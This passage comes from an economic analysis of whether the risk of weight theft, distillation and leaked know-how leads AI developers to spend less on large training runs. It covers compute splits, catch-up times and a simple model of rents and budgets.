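Forethought also argues from history that near-frontier experiments are not essential to progress in methods. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI computing, so the world can now run far fewer such experiments. If they were essential, progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

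That argument is about the world as a whole and may not hold within a single company. A company that raises its spending on a final run from $1 million to $100 million can also raise its spending on experiments a hundredfold, which lets it run as many experiments as before at any given fraction of the final run's size. The number of such experiments worldwide could still fall if fewer companies can afford to work at that scale. So the historical argument doesn't show that leading developers have managed with fewer large experiments.

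The number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run also depends on how "near-frontier" is defined. Forethought gives the example of an experiment that uses 1% of a developer's compute. By that definition, a developer can always run a hundred of them, however large its final training run is. The number can fall only if "near-frontier" is defined relative to the largest run and that run takes up a growing share of the developer's compute.

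In the early years, final runs plausibly grew faster than AI companies' total computing, since the largest runs once used only a small part of it. Recent evidence from OpenAI suggests the opposite. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, although part of that went to customers. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute still rose to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 probably had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI's final runs cost the same in total in 2025 as in 2024, their share of research compute spending fell from 9.6% to about 5%.

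GPT-4 fits the same pattern. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its final run accounted for about $40 million of the $90 million in hardware costs for its development, or 44%. The comparison with 9.6% is loose, because the $90 million covers work on one model and OpenAI's 2024 total covers all its research. Still, final runs most likely grew faster than experiments at first, and experiments have grown faster since about 2024, at least at OpenAI. That could easily reverse if developers go back to much larger pre-training runs.

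### The split and the fear of theft

A low share of compute for final training runs is no evidence that fear of theft is the reason. A developer that feared theft might avoid big runs, as the commenter in 2022 suggested, and spend most of its compute on experiments. A developer without that fear would do the same if it expected better methods to improve several future models, or wanted to avoid wasting a billion dollars on a bad one.

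Like OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai used most of their research compute for something other than final training runs, and Z.ai's share for final runs was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Fear that weights will be stolen can hardly explain this in their case, because both companies let anyone download the weights of many of their language models.

MiniMax and Z.ai might also be unusual because both are behind the leading developers. Denain and Wu point out that a follower should need fewer experiments, because it can learn what is worth trying from publications, rumours and the leaders' models. MiniMax's 22.6% seems to fit this, and Anthropic has accused the company of training on Claude's answers. But Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't fit well, and much of MiniMax's difference disappears without the video models. If followers do need fewer experiments, theft risk is even less likely to explain the difference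 from OpenAI, which would have a higher share for experiments simply because it has fewer companies to learn from.

Fear of theft could still have led OpenAI to move some money from final runs to experiments. The estimates are far too rough to detect a shift of a few percentage points.

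## Ways a model can be copied

A developer can lose its advantage even if nobody steals its model's weights. Rivals can train on the answers the model gives to customers, hire the people who built it, or build a similar model themselves a few months later, when chips and methods have become cheaper. The table compares these routes with theft of the weights. The last column matters most to a company deciding how large a run to pay for.

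| Route | What the copier gets | What the copier pays | Time | What the copier still lacks | If the original run is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The exact model | The cost of the theft | Usable as soon as the file arrives | Chips to serve it, the methods behind it, the next model | Theft costs about the same |
| Distillation | Part of the model's ability | A few million dollars for answers, plus its own training | Months | A strong model of its own to start from | Training costs up to ten times as much |
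| Loss of know-how | Methods it can reuse | Salaries or a spying operation, plus its own training | Months | Chips and a finished model | Training costs up to ten times as much |
| Independent catch-up | Its own model and its own know-how | A full run, at later and lower prices | Roughly 4 to 12 months in 2026 | The lead | Ten times as much, or a longer wait |

### Stolen weights

Public reporting up to December 2026 contains no confirmed theft of a leading developer's best model. That autumn, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of weights were known, compared with many reports of Chinese companies training on American models' answers. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, had just asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about every known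 attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. A thief leaves the original file in place, so the developer may never notice, and a developer that does notice has commercial reasons to keep the theft private. The best-known leak came from someone with legitimate access. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

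A thief can run a stolen model at once, but needs as much computation as the developer to produce each answer. A thief who copied all of Anthropic's models in 2025 and served the same customers would have avoided $4.1 billion in training costs but would still have needed $2.7 billion of computing. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state like Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. The developer could also undercut such a state by releasing its own best model.

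Banerjee thinks the weights are worth most before release, if the model speeds up AI research. If a company had an internal model that made its research go five times as fast, a country that stole it could speed up its own research too. Banerjee imagines a government paying $100 million or more for the weights of a model already on sale, but questions whether it would if an open model, whose weights anyone can download, is only a couple of months behind.

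Stealing a model costs about the same however much its developer spent on training. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills about 2 terabytes, whether its training cost $100 million or $1 billion. If the extra money went partly into a larger model, the thief needs more chips to run it. But under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a tenfold training budget makes each answer only about three times as expensive, so the thief's costs rise much more slowly than the developer's.

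The weights don't include the training code or the results of failed experiments. Banerjee expects a thief to learn the model's architecture from them but little else about how to build a better model, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents. A commenter on the essay thought a thief might also work out some of the training data. But Banerjee adds that an attacker who can reach the weights has probably also taken many of the research secrets.

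### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. A rival can pay for a model's outputs and train on them, which lets it avoid part of the research that went into the original model.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, about 150,000. The developers mostly targeted Claude's coding, reasoning and use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

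OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House China committee, according to Just Security. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a warning that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

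China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called an earlier White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States used the claims to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

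Anthropic's claim that the three companies used Claude heavily is fairly well supported. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. But Anthropic competes with these developers and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. How much Claude's answers helped the three companies is much less certain.

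Nathan Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, as he wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He estimated that the other two campaigns totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would be enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens.

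Answers are cheap compared with research. On Lambert's assumption, MiniMax's share was 130 to 325 billion tokens. At $30 per million, the price OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5's output, they would cost $3.9 million to $9.8 million, compared with MiniMax's $141 million for research compute. The company probably paid less for answers, since some of the tokens were its own questions, which cost less, and the agencies report that Chinese companies save money by buying subscriptions in bulk. Distillation can also take far less data. Epoch AI notes that distilling DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, takes about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $120,000 at the same price.

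The copier still has to train a model capable enough to learn from the answers. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models of several sizes, and their performance fell as their size decreased.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
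| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundredth the size of its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. From this and other patchy evidence, it guesses that distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but only partly because of distillation.

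Reinforcement learning limits the saving further, because the copier's model has to learn from its own attempts at problems, and generating those takes most of the computation. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today* that distillation matters less as developers put more into reinforcement learning. It still helps developers get started in a new field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics problems. Choosing a teacher is also a research problem, since the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from, and a badly matched teacher can make the student worse.

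Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also thinks distillation has been oversold and that Chinese developers would keep progressing without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that if American companies could stop distillation completely, the setback would be temporary and would mostly affect independent developers, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data. The agencies draw the opposite conclusion from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence is weak, since a company may buy a lot of data simply because it is cheap. Even the White House memo said that copiers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models and instead sell similar ones for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

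The argument intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open language model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's newer Fable model to make K3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

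Lambert explains that models pick up that habit from training on text another model wrote. The habit is therefore good evidence that K3's training text included Claude's answers, but nobody can tell from it which Claude model wrote them or how much they helped. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3, while the three agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

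A larger original run gives some protection against distillation. If distillation cuts the cost of training to a fifth, a copier spends $20 million to match a $100 million run and $200 million to match a $1 billion run. The copier saves 80% in both cases, but needs ten times as much money and ten times as many chips to match the larger run.

### Know-how

A rival that learns a developer's methods can use them for every later model, but it gets no finished model and has to pay for its own training run. The most prominent criminal case concerns the machines used for training. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

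Most know-how moves legally, when people change jobs. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. A rival could hire ten of them at double that salary for $7 million a year, although the most sought-after researchers cost far more. It can be hard to tell hiring from theft. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets, including source code. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint because xAI had alleged misconduct by its former employees but not by OpenAI itself.

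Competitors can also work out a method from very little information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough helps rivals just by proving that something is possible, because they will then put much more effort into it.

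A training method is worth more to a rival with a bigger budget. A method that doubles training efficiency saves $5 million for a company that would otherwise have spent $10 million on a run, and $500 million for one that would have spent $1 billion. Losing a method is therefore most damaging when it goes to a rival with plenty of chips, whereas stolen weights are most useful to someone who couldn't have afforded the training.

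Epoch AI doubts that the spread of methods helps smaller developers much in catching up, partly because methods spread in both directions. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, and the leading American developers read them. Distillation also happens in both directions. Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and from other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

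### How long a lead lasts

All these ways of copying a model shorten the catch-up gap, the time between a leading model's release and a rival's matching it. Epoch AI puts the gap for the best open models at about four months in 2026. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Dario Amodei wrote at the end of November that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones and that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

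Epoch AI's estimate covers open models from any country and is based on combined scores on public tests, while Amodei's is a judgement about Chinese models in general. Lambert thinks Chinese developers approach the tests in a way that makes their models look a little closer to the lead than they are, which would make a gap based on scores too short. The gap also depends on whether it is counted from a model's first internal use or from its release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model catches up four months after the release, the real gap is seven months, which is within Amodei's range.

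The gap also varies between skills. In September 2026 an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded from this that China's supposed six-month lag no longer holds in cybersecurity. The committee blames distillation for much of China's apparent progress, but distillation probably explains little in this case, because Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Z.ai did train on other American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

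Some catching up would happen without any copying. If chips and methods together make training about four times as cheap every year, as Epoch AI estimates, a rival can match a $1 billion run for $630 million after four months, $500 million after six months and $250 million after a year. Let C be the cost of the original run, B the rival's budget and s the factor by which copying makes the rival's training cheaper. The rival catches up after

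years = ln(C / (s × B)) / ln 4

The table applies this to rivals with a tenth and a hundredth of the original budget.

| Saving from copying (s) | Rival with a tenth of the budget | Rival with a hundredth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 40 months |
| Threefold | 10 months | 30 months |
| Fivefold | 6 months | 26 months |
| Sixfold | 4 months | 24 months |

A rival with a tenth of the budget would need a fivefold or sixfold saving to be only four to six months behind. Based on Epoch AI's evidence, that is at the upper end of what distillation could plausibly provide. But this calculation is crude, and the fourfold rate already includes methods that spread through publications and job changes. Chinese companies also can't freely buy the newest chips. If a Chinese company with a tenth of the budget benefited only from better methods, which cut the cost of training to about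 a third each year, it would be 25 months behind without copying.

The tenfold difference in budgets is uncertain. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai together, but the ratio between individual training runs may be smaller. A rival that spent half as much as the leader would catch up in six months without copying anything.

If the rival's budget stays the same, making the original run ten times as large adds 20 months to the lead in every row. Copying shortens the lead by a fixed number of months, such as 14 months for a fivefold saving. A thief with the weights gains the same ability immediately, however large the run was.

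### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the usual example of how cheaply a follower can train. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the training at 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek stated that it leaves out earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips.

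The $5.6 million figure is believable for what it includes. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation, that much compute would cost about $6.4 million. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (9.6% to 22.6%), a $5.6 million run would imply total research compute of about $25 million to $58 million.

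The best comparison for V3's cost is the $80 million that renting the chips for GPT-4 would have cost, since both are rental prices for a final run. GPT-4 cost about 14 times as much, but it came out 21 months earlier. If the cost of training an equally good model falls fourfold each year, it falls about 11-fold in that time. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so ordinary progress doesn't explain the whole difference in cost, but it leaves much less for copying to explain than the headline figure suggests.

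The three US agencies call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. If DeepSeek used a few billion tokens of other models' answers, their price wouldn't change the total much. The objection is stronger if "true cost" includes what OpenAI or Anthropic spent on the models that wrote the answers. But most of the models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek came out too late to have helped with the original V3, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, all from 2025. DeepSeek may have used those for later versions, and it could have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, for the original.

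### Whether spread-out engineering is harder to steal

The commenter in 2022 thought that engineering-heavy research was safer than a large run because it is naturally more spread out. Much of a developer's know-how is tacit: people can use it without being able to write it all down. An engineer may know from experience which warning signs matter in a months-long run. A departing employee takes only part of this know-how, and the new employer still has to fit it to its own code, chips and data.

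The followers' spending supports the commenter's view. MiniMax and Z.ai could learn from published research and the leaders' models, but their final training runs still used only a small part of their research compute. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that a company can't replace its own experiments with what it learns from others. Lambert likewise says it takes an enormous amount of work to get from a first set of distilled answers to a model as good as Kimi K3.

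Individual ideas are much easier to take. A person can tell a rival in one sentence that reinforcement learning works on problems whose answers a computer can check, and if the rival has good engineers, they can work out the details. A developer can therefore lose much of its lead even if most of its know-how stays secret.

Anthropic evidently thinks its research is at risk even though the research is spread out. In its prospectus, it warned investors that people might join the company under a false identity to get proprietary information, and that outsiders might pressure employees to share it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. To protect algorithmic secrets, it plans to move more of its research into the kind of restricted computing environment it has built for its most sensitive models, Mathur reported.

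Stolen weights already contain the results of the research, which is a deeper problem with the commenter's contrast. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a final run and $900 million on the experiments that made it work. A thief who copies the weights gets a model that took the whole billion dollars to produce. If the developer had reversed these amounts, the thief would get a different model, but would still need to copy only a single file. Moving money from runs to research therefore does little to protect the model on sale today.

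Research does more to protect a developer's next model than the one that was stolen. A thief who has only the weights can't repeat the work that produced them, while a year later the developer can train an equally good model for about a quarter of the cost, or a better one for the same money. In that sense the commenter was right that research is a safer investment, as long as the thief doesn't also take the methods.

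The public record contains many more cases of distillation and disputed know-how than of stolen weights, but it probably understates the theft of weights the most. A company can notice suspicious accounts and knows when an employee leaves for a competitor, whereas a government that had copied the weights would have good reason to hide it. The difference could also mean that weights are harder to steal than the commenter assumed.

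## How the risk of copying changes the best amount to spend

A developer that expects copiers to take part of a model's earnings has a reason to spend less on training it. Arrow (1962) made the general argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so a company that produces it can keep only part of the benefit and will invest too little.

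A company can't simply sell a discovery, because any buyer can reproduce the information and resell it. Patents help only partly, because the law can't sharply separate one piece of information from a similar one. The company can instead keep the discovery secret and profit from using it, much as AI developers sell a model's answers and keep the weights private. But Arrow thought that any productive use of information would reveal some of it, and that employees would take more of it to other firms. Distillation and hiring a rival's researchers are modern examples.

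Arrow compared private investment with investment in an ideal economy. By that standard, even a developer with perfect security may invest too little, because its customers get some benefits they don't pay for. The commenter in 2022 asked about a smaller gap, between what a company spends when theft is possible and what it would spend if theft were impossible. Arrow's argument shows which way the risk of theft changes spending, but not by how much.

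### A simple model of the budget

Economists call the extra profit a developer earns because rivals have nothing as good its rents. Suppose a training run of cost C earns rents, before subtracting the cost of the run, of

rents = A × C^t

A is larger when customers will pay more for a better model. The exponent t sets how quickly the rents grow with the cost of the run. At t = 0.5, a run four times as expensive earns twice as much, and at t = 0.8 it earns about three times as much. Returns diminish when t is below 1.

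Let p be the chance that somebody copies the model and d the part of the rents the developer then loses. On average it keeps the share

s = 1 − p × d

Its expected profit is s × A × C^t − C. The developer should enlarge the run until the last dollar brings in only a dollar of rents that it keeps, which happens at

C = (s × A × t)^(1/(1−t))

The best budget is therefore proportional to s^(1/(1−t)), which is s² at t = 0.5 and s⁵ at t = 0.8. The budget is more sensitive to s when t is high because the return on an extra dollar then falls only slowly as the run grows. If theft makes the last dollar unprofitable, the developer has to cut spending by a lot before the last dollar is profitable again.

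With a 20% chance of copying (p = 0.2) that would cost the developer half its rents (d = 0.5), the developer keeps 90% of the rents on average. If the best amount to spend without the risk of copying is $1 billion, the risk lowers it to $810 million at t = 0.5 (0.9² = 0.81) and $590 million at t = 0.8 (0.9⁵ = 0.59). These numbers, like the others used in the model, are illustrations, since nobody has measured p, d or t for a frontier model.

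The scaling law suggests that if the developer earns a fixed amount for each unit of reduction in the model's error, the best budget is proportional to about s^0.87, so it falls by a slightly smaller percentage than the rents do. The table compares this case with three values of t.

| How rents grow with the run | Cut in spending if copying takes 10% of rents | Expected loss that halves spending | Expected loss that cuts spending tenfold |
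|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value per unit of error | 9% | 55% | 93% |
| t = 0.5 | 19% | 29% | 68% |
| t = 0.8 | 41% | 13% | 37% |
| t = 0.9 | 65% | 7% | 21% |

Unless t is high, the risk of copying would cut the best amount to spend tenfold, say from $1 billion to $100 million, only if expected losses were very large. At t = 0.5, the developer would have to expect to lose 68% of its rents. If a copy costs the developer half its rents, even certain theft wouldn't cause a loss that large. At t = 0.8, the chance of theft would have to be 74%.

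The theft explanation depends heavily on t. Dubach recounts Dario Amodei's example of a model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million, with each new model costing about ten times as much as the last. If the market stayed the same and all revenue were profit, the $1 billion successor would bring in about $630 million at t = 0.5 and would just break even at t = 0.7. A developer that plans such a step must expect either a fairly high t or a market that grows between models. The market has grown, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier. Growth that fast would justify much bigger runs even at a low t.

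In a growing market, the risk of theft mostly delays large training runs. The cost of the largest runs has risen about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 19% cut in spending postpones a run of any given size by about three months, and a 41% cut by about seven. Even a tenfold cut would postpone it by only two years and eight months.

Developers also have little incentive to make the smaller cut. At t = 0.5, a developer that ignores the 10% loss and spends the full $1 billion expects a profit of $800 million, compared with $810 million from the best run. Developers can't forecast a model's revenue nearly accurately enough to notice that difference. At t = 0.8, the mistake costs proportionally more, reducing expected profit from $148 million to $125 million.

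### When the model understates or overstates the effect

A bigger model may attract more determined thieves. Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending adds ten percentage points to the chance of theft, and that the chance is 20% at the size the developer chooses. A larger run then earns more but puts all its rents at greater risk. The best budget falls by 27% instead of 19% at t = 0.5, and by 49% instead of 41% at t = 0.8.

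A shortage of chips, by contrast, can make the risk of theft irrelevant. With GPT-4's cluster and a sensible training time, OpenAI could have spent at most about $210 million on a run in 2022. If it had wanted to spend $1 billion, a moderate risk of theft would have lowered that figure to, say, $810 million or $590 million without changing the run. The risk of theft would have reduced actual spending only if the expected loss exceeded 54% of the rents at t = 0.5, or 27% at t = 0.8.

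### How long a model earns

The damage from a copy depends on how much time the original model has left to earn money when the copy comes into use, and the leading models earn money for only a short time.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Revenue over those four months was about $6 billion, and the computing to serve users cost about $4 billion. That left roughly $2 billion, but OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. After salaries, marketing and administration, almost nothing was left to pay for the research.

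The revenue covers all of OpenAI's products because no separate figures for GPT-5 are public, and the choice of four months of research is somewhat arbitrary. Sevilla and colleagues also note that some of that research will help later models. Still, competition shortened GPT-5's time as flagship without any known theft. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. If a thief had a copy ready at the end of GPT-5's four months, few customers would still have paid a premium for it.

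Anthropic's sales show a similar pattern. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If Anthropic released models at a steady rate and each sold evenly until a newer one replaced it, each model would earn revenue for at most seven and a half months. The true period may be a little longer, because fast sales growth raises recent models' share of revenue. Anthropic also told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

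Suppose the rents arrive evenly over a model's life. The table shows how much is left for a copier to take.

| When the copy comes into use | Four-month life | Six-month life | Twelve-month life |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two months later | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| Four months later | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Six months later | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The value of d is each of these figures multiplied by the fraction of the remaining rents that the developer loses. If a model has a six-month life, and a copy comes into use after two months and costs the developer half of the remaining rents, d = 0.33. At a 20% chance of theft, the best budget then falls by 13% at t = 0.5 or 29% at t = 0.8. In the worst case, a rival with plenty of chips steals the model before release and takes all the rents. The same chance of theft then cuts the best budget by 36% or 67%, which is still less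 than a tenfold reduction.

Falling prices limit what a late copy can earn. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics had dropped about five- to tenfold a year. TechCentral.ie reported that the investment research company Morningstar put the price of processing a fixed amount of text, with performance held constant, at $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in late 2026. That drop works out at roughly sevenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices fell more than tenfold over the two years to March 2025, though the drop varied widely between tasks.

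If prices fall sevenfold a year, a thief who waits twelve months can charge only a seventh of the original price. Rents don't necessarily fall as fast as prices, because serving a model also gets cheaper. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing. That left about $10.8 billion, compared with the at least $5.93 billion it spent on training, research and internal use of its models. So a thief could have taken much more from Anthropic in 2026 than from OpenAI in late 2025.

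The number of customers who would leave for a copy is harder to estimate. Some evidence comes from Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests on to AI models. Open models handled 13% of its text in April 2026 and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie. Customers evidently gave cheap models much of their work but kept paying for Claude. An exact copy of Claude would probably take more of the spending than the open models did, provided the thief had enough chips and customers trusted the seller.

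A stolen model can also reduce what its successor earns, because customers compare the new model with the best alternative. That loss should end once rivals would have matched the stolen model anyway. Epoch AI estimates that open models take about four months to catch up.

However, models earn money for only a short time because of present competition, and that may change. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) lists among its main takeaways that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors. If a model did that well enough to keep its developer ahead for years, a stolen copy would be far more damaging, even if the thief needed several months to put it to use.

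### Rivals who need time to catch up

A larger run lengthens the developer's lead over rivals who still have to train their own model, and this changes the best amount to spend.

By the earlier catch-up formula, if the rival has a budget B and copying makes its training k times cheaper, the lead in years is

ln(C / (k × B)) / ln 4

Suppose being ahead is worth r dollars a year. Expected profit is r times the lead, minus C, and the best run costs

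C = r / ln 4 ≈ 0.72 × r

The saving from copying, k, does not affect the best amount to spend, because it shortens the lead by the same number of months whatever the run costs, though it does affect whether the whole project makes a profit. The table assumes that the rival has $100 million and that being ahead is worth $1.39 billion a year, which makes $1 billion the best amount to spend on the run.

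| Saving from copying | Lead | Rents | Profit from a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | $2.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Threefold | 10 months | $1.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Fivefold | 6 months | $0.7 billion | a loss of $0.3 billion |

A developer facing a threefold saving should still carry out the full billion-dollar run, but one facing a fivefold saving should abandon it. Under these assumptions, fear of distillation would lead to either full-sized runs or none, rather than the steady stream of smaller runs that the commenter was trying to explain.

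The risk of weight theft reduces the best amount to spend on a training run, because theft immediately ends the developer's lead and makes the extra spending worthless. A 20% chance of losing the whole lead on the day of release lowers the best amount from $1 billion to $800 million. This calculation assumes that the rival's budget stays fixed and that each month of lead is worth the same amount. If the rival matched every increase in the developer's spending, a larger run would not extend the lead.

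Competition can also make a developer train more often. Say that being ahead all year earns $3 billion and each run costs $500 million. If each lead lasts twelve months, one run a year is enough. If copiers shorten it to four months, the developer needs three runs and spends $1.5 billion, which still leaves $1.5 billion in profit. At two months it needs six runs, and the profit is gone. Faster copying therefore raises total spending until the developer gives up, but the increase comes from more frequent runs, so it wouldn't show up in the size of any single run.

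Arrow gave another reason why losing profit from an old product can encourage investment in a new one. A monopolist that replaces its own product gives up the profit it was already making, so it gains only the increase. If a developer's current model earns $2 billion a year and its next model would earn $3 billion in its place, the new model adds $1 billion a year. If thieves have copied the current model and reduced its earnings to $500 million, the same new model adds $2.5 billion.

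The argument holds only if the developer believes it can protect the next model better than the last. If it expects theft to reduce the $3 billion to $750 million as well, the new model adds only $250 million. Arrow's comparison also assumed that nobody else could invent a better product. An AI developer that avoids replacing a model to protect its existing sales is likely to lose them to another developer anyway, so it already has a strong incentive to replace its own models.

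### Dividing the money between runs and research

The commenter suspected that theft pushes companies from large runs towards research. The model can test this if rents depend on both X, the spending on the run, and Y, the spending on research:

rents = A × X^a × Y^b

If thieves take part of these rents, they take part of what both the run and the research contributed, because the stolen weights contain the results of both. Theft therefore makes the developer cut spending on each by the same proportion, and the best ratio of X to Y stays at a to b whatever share of the rents the developer keeps.

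Research gains an advantage over the training run only through later models. Suppose the last dollar spent on the run earns $1 from the current model, while the last dollar spent on research earns 40 cents from the current model and 60 cents from later ones. Without copying, the two are equally good. The table shows how much of the $1 earned the developer keeps in different cases.

| What copiers take | Kept from the run | Kept from research |
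|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 30% of the current model's rents | $0.70 | $0.88 |
| 30% of the current model's rents, and half of the later benefit through leaked know-how | $0.70 | $0.58 |
| 30% of every model's rents, with no leaked know-how | $0.70 | $0.70 |

The commenter's suspicion is right if the developer expects to lose this model but protect the next ones. If thieves are just as likely to steal each later model, theft also reduces the later benefits of research, and the developer has no reason to change how it divides spending between the large run and research. If know-how leaks more easily than weights, the developer should favour the large run. A run can also keep earning revenue through later releases. OpenAI apparently built its flagship models on one pre-trained model for about 18 months.

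Arrow expected companies to neglect the most basic research most. Its main use is to help with further research, which makes it much harder to value in advance or charge for than a finished product. This is nearly the opposite of the commenter's view, but Arrow was considering discoveries that other firms can use, while the commenter was thinking of skills spread over a large staff. Experience of keeping a huge cluster running is more like those skills, and a training trick that fits in one sentence is more like the discoveries Arrow considered.

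### Whether insurance solves the problem

Another commenter in 2022 thought fairly affordable insurance would solve the problem of theft. To break even, an insurer has to charge at least the loss it expects to pay. For a $1 billion run with rents of $2 billion, if a theft would lose the developer half the rents, the premium would be at least $200 million at a 20% chance of theft and $10 million at a 1% chance.

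The premium takes the same share of the rents that a thief would take on average, p × d, so buying insurance does not make the best run any larger. The insurance is cheap only when theft is unlikely and p × d is therefore small, in which case theft hardly affects the best budget anyway.

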